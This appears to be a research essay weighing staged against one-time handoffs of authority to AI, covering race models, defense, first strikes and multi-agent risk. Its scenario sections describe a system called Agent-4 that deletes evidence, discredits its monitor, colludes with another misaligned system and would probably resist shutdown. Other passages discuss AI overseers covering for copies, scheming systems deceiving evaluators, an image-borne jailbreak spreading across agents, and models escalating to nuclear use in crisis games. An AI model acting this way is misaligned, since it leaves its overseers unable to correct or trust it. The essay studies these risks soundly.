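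Accounts of the damage differ. On October 26 the trade publication SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but no mass exploitation. In early November Ferreira described the exploit as ravaging servers. A month later Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether it had been a real emergency or an overreaction.

The harm in these cases consists of stolen money and data, propaganda, and temporary website outages. Some of it is serious, but none comes close to an existential catastrophe, and there is no simple way to extrapolate from one to the other. A criminal who wants a ransom needs the victim to survive. Someone trying to cause a catastrophe would have different motives and would probably need different capabilities.

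The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence about p. If, for two years, ten actors had been able to cause one and none had, that record would still be compatible with a p of up to about 14% a year at the 95% confidence level. And if current systems can't cause an existential catastrophe at all, the absence of one is almost no evidence about systems that can. The misuse of 2025 and 2026 shows that people quickly put new capabilities to harmful use, but it doesn't provide a value for p.

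### Whether defense can keep up

The main reply to the many-actors argument is that defensive capabilities spread too, so each actor's chance of success may fall as the number of actors grows. Software owners can find and patch flaws in their code, companies that make DNA to order can screen out dangerous requests, and AI developers can monitor their services for misuse. If ten times as many actors have a dangerous capability but each is a tenth as likely to succeed, the total danger hardly changes.

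AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the strongest systems can act before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Open models can also help defenders. Moonshot argues that they let more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that otherwise get little attention. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, expects that systems that stop one attack will stop millions more. The risk researcher Henry Papadatos says this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

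In software, both could be right at different times. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), argue that growing investment by both sides can favor attackers at first and defenders later. When nobody searches hard for flaws, a little more searching mostly turns up ones the other side doesn't know about, and an attacker needs only one. Defenders gain the advantage when both sides search exhaustively, because they have already found and fixed most of what attackers discover. Powerful AI might bring defenders to that point fairly quickly if they fix flaws as fast as they find them.

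The PHP case is least reassuring on that condition. Sandle (2026), in *PHP2Shell exposes cybersecurity’s new AI paradox*, argues that finding flaws is becoming easier than fixing them. The ten weeks between discovery and patch are shorter than a lag of six or seven months, so defenders with early access could in principle repair a flaw of this kind before open-weight models can find it. But a patch protects only the machines whose owners install it, and Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. Attackers can also learn where to look from a published patch. For software, then, attackers seem to have the advantage in the short run, mainly because repair is slow. People could speed it up, and an AI system with limited authority might do that sort of work well.

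Biology seems to favor attackers for reasons that are harder to overcome. A pathogen that spreads between people copies itself, while each dose of a vaccine has to be made, delivered and given to someone. Regulators first authorized a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. Screening DNA orders can stop some attacks earlier. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues showed that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that DNA companies' screening software often missed them. They worked with the software's makers on a fix, after which it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Defenders adapted here too, but missing 3% is worrying if a single success is enough. This evidence comes from computer tests and a natural pandemic, not from an actual attack using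 AI, so it supports only a tentative judgment.

Installing patches, screening DNA orders and watching for misuse all require much less authority than stabilizing the world. An early stage of a handoff could include them, and if they worked, p would fall and the handoff might look more like case B. But dangers from different domains add up. Suppose that half of each actor's 1% chance comes from hacking and half from biology. A perfect defense of computer networks would then lower the yearly danger from 50 actors from 39% to 22%. That is still more than four times the danger in case A, so giving AI early authority over computer networks alone would not make a long handoff safe.

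## Racing between developers during the handoff

Open-weight models make dangerous capabilities widely available some months after the leading developers have them. A leading developer's closest rivals reach those capabilities sooner, and they keep working while the leader hands authority to AI in stages. A staged handoff therefore uses up lead time, the period a developer can spend on safety before a rival catches up.

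### What checking costs

Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. It gives its AI systems responsibility for one part of its safety research, has people check the results for two months, and only then gives them the next part. After three such stages the rival has caught up.

In that extreme case, the company stops improving its systems during each check. A company that only slows down loses less. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) revisits the earlier model's 18-month advance and finds that it would still take only about 22 months if a laboratory cut capability research from half of its computing power to a quarter. This is partly because the laboratory's computing power keeps growing.

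Checking also slows the work that AI systems do. If checking takes people a fraction f of the time they would have needed to do the work themselves, the work can go at most 1/f times as fast as human work, even if the AI systems' part takes no time. If checking takes a tenth of that time, the speedup is at most 10. For a speedup of 100, checking can take at most 1% of that time, and for 500, at most 0.2%.

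Leading US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Rivals can also make a lot of progress in a few months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that the length of the mostly software-related tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, AI systems could complete tasks about ten times as long after one year and a hundred times as long after two.

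A handoff with two-year stages would outlast any of these leads. A developer racing alone would have to fit all its stages into a few months and still leave part of its lead for the AI systems, which need time after the last transfer to align their successors before a rival catches up. In their Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt and Stastny guess that AI systems that start out well prepared would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. They expect that nobody will know how much lead the systems need, so developers will have to guess how to divide their lead.

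### The case for handing over early

Greenblatt and Stastny think a developer in a great hurry, with no way to buy more time, should probably defer fully to AI systems only slightly more capable than the minimum needed. They don't argue for this, but another writer's 2026 essay on Greenblatt's work gives a numerical argument for it.

In the essay's example, a company's rival is three months from a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software so fast that capabilities rise sharply without new hardware. To deal with that safely, the company may need breakthroughs in machine learning, the theory of agents and philosophy that would ordinarily take 25 to 125 years, by the essay's estimate. Fitting that work into three months would mean going 100 to 500 times as fast.

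The essay argues that AI systems could manage this if they reasoned about hard-to-check questions as well as good human researchers do. They might think 50 times as fast. Replacing 1,000 people with 100,000 AI workers might contribute a factor of 10 to 20, and working around the clock a factor of 3. The three factors multiply to between 1,500 and 3,000.

Close oversight would remove most of that speed. The essay considers a company that wants to limit its chance of losing control to about 5% if its AI systems are scheming, meaning secretly working against it. People would have to read the research, learn the new techniques and develop new intuitions, which is roughly as hard as doing the work. The essay allows that methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, might make a tenfold speedup possible, but not a hundredfold one.

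| Speedup | Time for 25 years of work | Time for 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (close oversight) | 2.5 years | 12.5 years |
| 100 | 3 months | 15 months |
| 500 | 18 days | 3 months |

On these figures, only AI systems working without constant checks could finish before the rival. Nobody could then stop a scheming system, so the essay recommends handing over to weaker systems, which are less able to deceive their evaluators, and doing it early enough to leave them time.

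None of these figures was measured. The conclusion depends heavily on how much conceptual work safety requires, which nobody knows, and on the tenfold limit on supervised work, which no experiment supports. If the company needed 5 years of work and had a six-month lead, a tenfold speedup would be enough, and it could keep close oversight and still finish in time. Even under the essay's own numbers, the company could do some checking. If its AI systems could work 1,500 times as fast as people, it could give up two thirds of that speed and still reach 500. That would leave time for spot checks, though perhaps not for checks that would catch a careful schemer.

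The essay broadly accepts the arguments but warns against relying on such a long chain of uncertain steps. One limitation it lists is that the calculation treats a catastrophe after one month as no worse than one after six, even though in the extra five months governments might act, developers might reach an agreement, or the rival might fail. A premature handoff to schemers would lose those chances.

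### How delay can feed on itself

The same essay describes a runaway pattern that a slow developer could fall into. Suppose a company has a six-month lead and needs 50 years of conceptual work, so its AI systems must work at 100 times human speed. It spends three months testing them. The systems must now work at 200 times human speed, which they can't, so the company trains a stronger model. Training takes a month and raises the required speed to 300 times human speed. The stronger model is harder to trust, so the company tests it for another month. That leaves one month, and the required speed is now 600 times human speed.

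Each extra month of caution leaves the company relying on a more capable system that it has less time to examine. More capable systems are better at hiding their actions. They may also be more likely to scheme, but this is uncertain because if a model learns from fewer examples, developers might be able to train it on better ones and grade its behavior more carefully.

A company can escape the pattern if a stronger model brings a large enough speedup, or if someone slows the rival down. It could also limit the damage by fixing the testing time in advance and refusing to train a stronger model when that time runs out. Still, the pattern is the best argument in the race literature against open-ended staging. The length of a staged handoff depends on its results, so a single disappointing result may use up a developer's short lead.

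### A model of the race

A close race may also lead developers to take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

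A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. In the simplest case nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, so all the teams choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and then it has only added ε to the risk of disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

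s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If this formula gives a value above 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams or increasing enmity lowers s, and making skill matter more raises it.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
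|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowledge adds danger because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks, as does a leader that knows a rival is close. But when skill and enmity both matter little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. And when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, adding teams lowers the risk because a weak team that cuts corners is then unlikely to win.

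When every team's capability is known, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If pausing between transfers counts as a precaution that slows a team down, a leader can stage the handoff carefully only in proportion to its lead. However, the model includes no danger from waiting and only one choice of safety level, so it can explain why developers would skip stages but can't show that skipping them is safer. If anything, it suggests that racing makes a hasty one-time handoff more dangerous, because the winner has taken fewer precautions.

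### When developers can respond to each other

Real developers watch their rivals and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to a maximum speed of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, less than 1. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

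The outcome depends on how this risk compares with the rewards of getting ahead. Fudenberg and Koh represent the danger of racing as a constant hazard rate. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the hazard rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain restraint. If it is above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and an unconditional race is not. Between these thresholds, both are equilibria, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

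In one example from the middle range, a firm slightly in the lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both firms end up permanently safe. If the rival always races, slowing down first earns the leader 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit flow, compared with 0.3448 for racing immediately. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to make a profit-seeking firm race, even though both firms would do better if they both slowed down.

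Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in this model. A firm that can hide its newest systems for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more to gain from cheating. The apparent conflict with Armstrong and colleagues arises because their teams choose a safety level once and can't respond to a rival. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish cheating by racing again, but only if they see it. Openness about a staged handoff could therefore encourage restraint among developers who can respond to each other, but weaken it among those who each expect to make one decisive choice.

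Gan estimates that a common limit on research, chosen to serve the joint interests of three racing laboratories, would stretch the advance from 18 months to 69 and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. The 18-month and 75% figures for racing are again the AI Futures Project's illustrative ones. The large benefit depends on safety knowledge building up steadily.

If a single laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Competition for commercial gain explains most of the difference between how fast developers move when they race and how fast they would move if they coordinated. Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, to have little effect on speed because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit how fast the companies develop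 AI.

A developer could fit several long stages into 69 months, but not into 18 months of racing. The argument from racing is therefore strongest against a developer that hands off in stages while its competitors do not.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic, a leading developer, recently slowed part of its work on its own. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long initial phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main purpose was to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the delay, and Amodei said the company would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

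Anthropic delayed one training run while the rest of its research went on. The AI Futures Project's modeling suggests that this delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

Restricting research itself has more effect. Anthropic also plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence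 by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait would delay it by only about four months, because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two.

The figure of 2 to 3 days shows how little a developer slows down when it holds back one part of its work, not how rivals respond when it slows down. If the estimate is right, the delay probably also shortened Anthropic's lead in dangerous capabilities by only a few days, though the company may have lost more in sales. Six weeks of security and alignment work would be well worth that loss.

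In a staged handoff, a developer might delay a transfer of authority for six weeks to run a check, continue its research in the meantime, and keep most of its lead. But its systems and those of other developers would become more capable during the check.

A developer that stopped all research on its own would give up far more. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that if things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, but only 60% when another company does, Anthropic makes the world less safe by stopping. But every developer can apply this reasoning to itself. If each one thinks its own project is the safest, all of them will keep going, including those that are wrong.

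Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he wants the whole field to slow down. Lifland goes further and recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead. In their roadmap, Greenblatt and Larsen consider having the leading developer stop, let its rivals overtake it, and give its safety research to whoever eventually hands over authority, but they doubt any chief executive would agree.

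*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, also describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

### Plans to stop every rival

A developer could also try to end the race by using its AI to stop other developers. In a 2022 essay on pivotal act intentions, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argued that such an intention does harm long before anyone acts on it. If a company plans to shut down its competitors by force, those competitors have more reason to win the race, and they may fear for their own safety if the attack goes wrong. Departing employees will spread word of the plan. Inside the company, suspicion grows as more people join, and people feel pressure to use a powerful system quickly, before someone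 stops them.

Critch agrees that uncontrolled AI could cause human extinction and that the world can't let unsafe projects run forever. He denies that the first company to build AGI must therefore stop the others itself. Before reaching that point, it could show alarming capabilities to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the whole field. Critch even supports developing ways to disable dangerous hardware in an emergency, as long as AI companies aren't the ones planning to use them. His objection therefore applies to a one-time handoff that a company plans in order to overpower its rivals, and has much less force against one that governments arrange openly.

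Defenders of pivotal acts had several replies. One commenter pointed out that governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, despite frightening demonstrations and many proposals to regulate it. The commenter thought that acting alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than persuading the major governments to act together, even after allowing for hostile reactions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, suggested that Critch start with the easier task of getting gain-of-function research banned. Another commenter argued that developers already have so many reasons to race that one more hardly matters. A more moderate reply was that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but that a responsible team that finds itself able to carry one out should do it.

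Critch answered that a team must prepare before it can carry out such an act, and that others will react to the preparation. About a year later, the commenter who had raised gain-of-function research conceded that the world had moved slightly closer to governments stopping dangerous AI work. The events of 2026 partly support each side. Companies and the White House responded to alarming capabilities, as Critch expected, but the agreement they reached doesn't limit the speed of development.

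The claim that one more reason to race hardly matters seems right for companies that already compete for an enormous prize. It is less convincing for states, which can also sabotage their rivals. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state making a bid for AI dominance should expect preventive sabotage, which might begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and escalate to physical attacks on datacenters. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and regard it as stabilizing. Fudenberg and Koh cite the proposal as one way the United States and China might sustain cooperation.

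A one-time handoff that gives one country's AI systems enough power to stabilize the world would look very much like such a bid. Its defenders could reply that a quick transfer gives rivals less time to notice and attack, while a staged one leaves datacenters exposed for months or years. But rivals who expect a quick transfer have a reason to attack before it begins, on weaker evidence. They can also see that sabotage against them has been considered, since Greenblatt and Stastny openly list it among the ways AI systems might buy time after a handoff. Small, visible stages would threaten rivals less. If the fear of sabotage slowed every country's AI program, it could also give a staged handoff some of the time it needs.

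## Many partly empowered AI systems compared with one stabilizing actor

People planning a handoff have to decide how quickly to transfer authority and how many AI systems should receive it. The argument against gradual handoff tends to merge these decisions. Its fourth premise, that many partly empowered AI systems add dangers of their own, is about the number of systems, but its conclusion is about speed. People could combine speed and number in four ways:

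| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| One transfer | On a set day, a government puts a single system in charge of stopping dangerous AI projects everywhere. | A treaty takes effect, and five systems from different countries receive that authority jointly. They can use it only when three agree. |
| Several transfers | A company gives one line of AI systems control of its research, then of its security, then of its strategy. | Three rival companies each give their own systems a little more control every few months. |

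A staged handoff therefore doesn't have to leave many systems holding power. In Slowdown, the gentler ending of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), an American company gives growing authority to Safer-1, Safer-2, Safer-3 and Safer-4 in turn. And a one-time handoff can create several powerful systems in a single day, as the treaty in the table would.

A gradual handoff may indirectly increase the number of powerful AI systems, because it gives rivals time to empower their own before the handoff is complete. The dangers of having many such systems are a reason to hurry only if a faster handoff would stop rivals from doing this.

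People should count different things for different dangers. In the scenario, 400,000 copies of Safer-3 are running in February 2028, but they share the same training and would probably share any flaw. The risk of war between AI systems depends on how many have different goals or owners, while the risk of a coup depends on how many people would have to agree before anyone could misuse a system.

### Enough power to take over, too little to help

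In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo predicts that most people in charge of AI programs will hand over trust too early, while the risks still outweigh the benefits. He expects them to hand over decisions too late, keeping humans in the loop long after human involvement mostly slows things down. Between the two handoffs, there might be an awkward period in which superhuman AI systems run their own datacenters and are free to improve themselves. They would be able to take over the world, but would lack permission to handle problems they could solve much faster than people.

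This is one way a handoff could turn into case C, in which the hazard rate rises from 5% to 7% a year. Suppose outside dangers stay at 5% and AI systems able to seize control add 2%. If the systems could cut the outside dangers to 1% once people let them act, the total would fall to 3%. Each year of waiting for that permission would then carry a 7% hazard instead of 3%.

People could shorten the gap by handing over decisions sooner or by handing over trust later. In one version of Kokotajlo's ideal world, people hand over trust and decisions together, once they have a high degree of assurance. In another, they eventually hand over decisions but never hand over trust, because AI systems watch one another closely enough to prevent a takeover. The danger of the gap is therefore not in itself a reason to hurry.

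Kokotajlo also allows that the gap might make sense. A nonprofit's board may be sure that a candidate for chief executive is honest and would obey every order, and still refuse to hire them because they have different values or a greater appetite for risk. Another reader of the draft added that AI systems need to be wise and competent at tasks that people can hardly check, such as choosing a company's safety strategy, and must actually try to do them well. This reader thought ensuring this might be harder than ensuring that the systems don't seek power. If so, humans would be right to keep some decisions even after they had lost the ability to take power back.

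### The Slowdown ending as an example

In the Slowdown ending, the company OpenBrain has shut down its misaligned system Agent-4 by November 2027. Its replacement, Safer-1, is also misaligned, but it reasons in text that people can read. An Oversight Committee of ten to twenty executives and officials must approve any change to the document that sets out the AI's goals. By January researchers have built Safer-2, which is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. Because of this caution, OpenBrain has lost its lead over its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

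Safer-3 arrives in February. It outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task and can explain how to make an organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. Its political role is only to give advice, and it sets out three strategies toward China: hold back, race, or make a deal. It also thinks it could reduce the risk of losing control of its successors if it had more freedom to proceed cautiously. The President decides to race. In April, Safer-3 designs Safer-4, and AI systems write most of the safety tests. The human researchers know that if Safer-4 is misaligned, they won't find out until it is too late. The United States and China both build robot armies until July, when the AI systems negotiate the deal that human diplomats failed to reach in December.

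For five months, humans kept control of the most important decision while the AI systems' ability to do harm kept growing. Giving Safer-3 authority over diplomacy in February might have avoided the arms buildup. But the same story also gives a reason not to hurry. Giving Safer-1 full authority would have empowered a misaligned system, and researchers had to build and discard many other misaligned models before they found a training method that worked.

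The example shows how a gap could arise, but not how likely one is. Kokotajlo has since criticized it himself. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario with several leading companies, he admits that the real Agent-4 would probably have resisted being shut down.

It is also hard to say when the gap began. Kokotajlo puts the large trust handoff in September 2027, with Agent-4, and the large decision handoff ten months later, in July 2028. But OpenBrain took Agent-4's power away between those dates. If trust passed to AI again only with Safer-4 in April, the gap lasted three months. OpenBrain's chief executive was already running most decisions past Safer-3 in February. Another reader of Kokotajlo's draft suggested the term "epistemic handoff" for leaders who decide for themselves but rely on an AI's briefings.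 If an epistemic handoff counts as handing over decisions, the decision handoff came before April and there was no gap.

The reader who found "trust handoff" too vague had this sort of problem in mind. Unless someone says where trust begins, nobody can show that a forecast of an early trust handoff was wrong. One person may say people should never hand over trust, and another may say they inevitably will, without the two really disagreeing. Kokotajlo replied that the concepts are testable, though he agreed that they should be easier to measure.

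This objection weakens the forecast more than the worry behind it. People can still ask whether they could shut down a particular system tomorrow, and which useful things it needs permission to do. The answers would reveal a dangerous gap even if nobody could agree when it started.

### First strikes

Several powerful AI systems may also threaten one another. Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2024 that this danger would remain even if every system obeyed its owner. If nobody stops AGI from spreading, many groups will eventually control systems that can improve themselves. One group could hide its system, let it improve in secret, and attack before the others noticed. Herd compared this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, where nobody can punish an attack in a later round. He thought the first to attack would probably win.

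A small example shows why even people who prefer peace might attack. Suppose two rivals each value complete victory at 1, defeat at 0 and lasting peace at 0.8. Whoever attacks first has a 60% chance of winning, and the victim of a surprise attack has a 20% chance. If r is the chance that the other side will attack, the two choices are worth:

waiting = 0.8 × (1 − r) + 0.2 × r = 0.8 − 0.6r

attacking now = 0.6

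Attacking is the better choice when r is above one third. Each side may then attack just because it fears the other will, and each can see that the other has the same fear.

The danger falls if a victim can recover and strike back. If the victim had a 40% chance of winning after a surprise attack, r would have to exceed one half before attacking was worthwhile. Nuclear states get some of this protection from submarines, which can retaliate after an attack on land. An AI system might get it by keeping copies in many secure places, but a rival that had improved enough in secret might overcome them all. Having more rivals makes an attack by one of them more likely, though an attacker also has to worry about the rivals that remain.

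In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how AI models behave in crises of this kind. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself. In every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They moved at the same time and had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident.

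The models escalated readily. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, within four turns, in a scenario about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation had escalated an already extreme choice.

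Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline, and its win rate rose from 0% to 75%. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, whose other features may explain some of the difference. The models were also tested only in a simulated world where they had to win or lose, and they might act differently with real authority. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that AI systems would calm a crisis between their owners.

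They also suggest that a government making a one-time handoff might avoid a long period of rivalry between AI systems but provoke an attack just before the transfer. A rival that expects to lose all its influence on a known date faces something like Payne's deadline.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

AI systems can also cause harm together without attacking one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides such failures into three kinds. In miscoordination, systems with the same goal choose incompatible actions. In conflict, systems with partly different goals reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none, a definition that covers overfishing as well as war. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, as when one system covers up for another it is supposed to oversee.

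To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5 to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to move left, as in India. A separate model described road scenes to both, and each decided what to do. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Either convention would have worked if both models had followed it.

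GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current systems, and Hammond and colleagues expect better communication to reduce miscoordination, but they warn that greater ability could make conflict and collusion worse. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark they describe, groups of AI agents shared a fishery, a pasture or an environment they could pollute. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. In a study of German gasoline stations, adopting pricing algorithms raised margins by 28% where two stations competed. Such algorithms can learn that collusion is profitable without anyone intending it.

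These dangers are hard to find by testing systems one at a time. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that safety tests of single agents can't predict collusion or cascading failures, in which one system's error spreads to others. *Institutional AI* (2026), summarizing work by Bisconti and colleagues, adds that correlated failures and collusion can arise even when every system follows its own rules, and that systems responsible for oversight may take part. A government could therefore check five systems carefully, give each some authority, and discover the most serious problem only when the systems began working together.

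The harm might also build up slowly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden AI takeover, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken markets, political institutions and public trust. These disruptions reinforce one another until a modest shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover. Many partly empowered AI systems could plausibly cause this sort of damage, since each would control something important and none would be responsible for the whole.

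If Kasirzadeh is right, the hazard rate in one stage of a handoff depends partly on the damage from earlier stages. A world that seemed to get through the first four years safely might have become much more fragile. But the argument only describes how a catastrophe could happen and includes no estimate of how likely one is. A single AI system could also weaken society gradually if it made the same mistake everywhere.

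### Systems that watch each other

Hammond and colleagues catalogue the risks of having several advanced AI systems, but they say that they almost entirely leave out the benefits, which include greater robustness and a wider distribution of power. Their catalogue therefore can't show that one system would be safer.

In the most promising arrangement, AI systems monitor each other. Kokotajlo describes different models from different companies inspecting one another's weights and internal activity, so that people lose control only if all the systems conspire. Suppose five systems share authority and can act only when three agree. A misaligned system would need two accomplices, and an honest system would report the attempt to recruit it. If each of the other systems has an independent 20% chance of being misaligned, there is a 4% chance that the first two it approaches are both misaligned.

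The value of having several systems depends on how many misaligned systems it takes to cause a catastrophe. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that each system has a 20% chance of being misaligned and that a catastrophe happens whenever at least that many are misaligned. In the last column, that 20% includes a 15% chance of a shared flaw that makes all five systems misaligned.

| Misaligned systems needed for a catastrophe | One system in total | Five independent systems | Five systems that may share a flaw |
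|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 67% | 37% |
| A majority | 20% | 6% | 15% |
| All | 20% | 0.03% | 15% |

Adding AI systems is dangerous if a single misaligned one can do irreparable harm, but it helps a great deal if the others can stop it, provided that their flaws are independent. Much of the disagreement over whether many systems are safer than one stabilizing actor is about which of these cases is closer to the truth.

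In the AI Futures Project's scenario, honest and misaligned AI systems each have some advantages. Honest systems can point to real evidence, and they can expect human help if people work out which systems to trust. Misaligned systems can break laws, act without waiting for permission, and exploit any field where causing harm is easier than preventing it, as may be the case in biology. The scenario concludes that a greater variety of AI systems has an uncertain effect on the outcome.

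In the story, the US government orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, an aligned system from a competing company, to examine each other. Officials keep the copies that do the testing apart from the rest to prevent collusion. Within a week, the systems run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has already removed the clearest evidence from its records, and it casts suspicion on Elara-3, so human scientists find the results ambiguous.

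The President shuts Agent-4 down anyway, because it is more likely than not to be misaligned. Having a second system makes this much easier, since the country can move most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elara-3's developer. This is perhaps the most practical benefit of avoiding a single point of failure, because a country with only one advanced system might have kept running it out of fear of falling behind China.

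But the shutdown comes too late, because Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and has joined forces with China's main system, which is also misaligned. It later spreads its weights around the world, and more than a dozen governments begin using it for small tasks. Many then give it more power as tensions rise. Eventually the misaligned systems negotiate with Elara-3 and obtain rights to three quarters of the resources in space. In this story, a staged handoff to many systems goes badly because governments adopt a system that others have good reason to distrust.

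### Similar systems and shared flaws

Mutual monitoring protects people only if the monitors don't share faults. Hammond and colleagues expect many AI agents to run on a small number of underlying models, because only wealthy companies can afford to build the best ones. Different companies also train their models on overlapping data, and sometimes on text that other models wrote. Several AI systems monitoring one another may therefore offer much less protection than the same number of independent systems would.

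Attackers could also exploit a shared weakness. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Gu and colleagues examined networks of up to a million AI agents. A single manipulated image could make one agent ignore its safety rules and pass harmful instructions to others through ordinary exchanges. The number of steps needed to reach the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. If the number of compromised agents doubled at every step, twenty steps would be enough to reach a million.

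Similar AI systems may not need to communicate to collude. Two copies of one model might cooperate because each expects the other to make the same choice. Hammond and colleagues discuss this as a possible way to avoid conflict, since a system may not attack if it expects its copy to mirror its decision. The same reasoning could lead an AI overseer to ignore a copy's misbehavior because it expects the copy to do the same for it.

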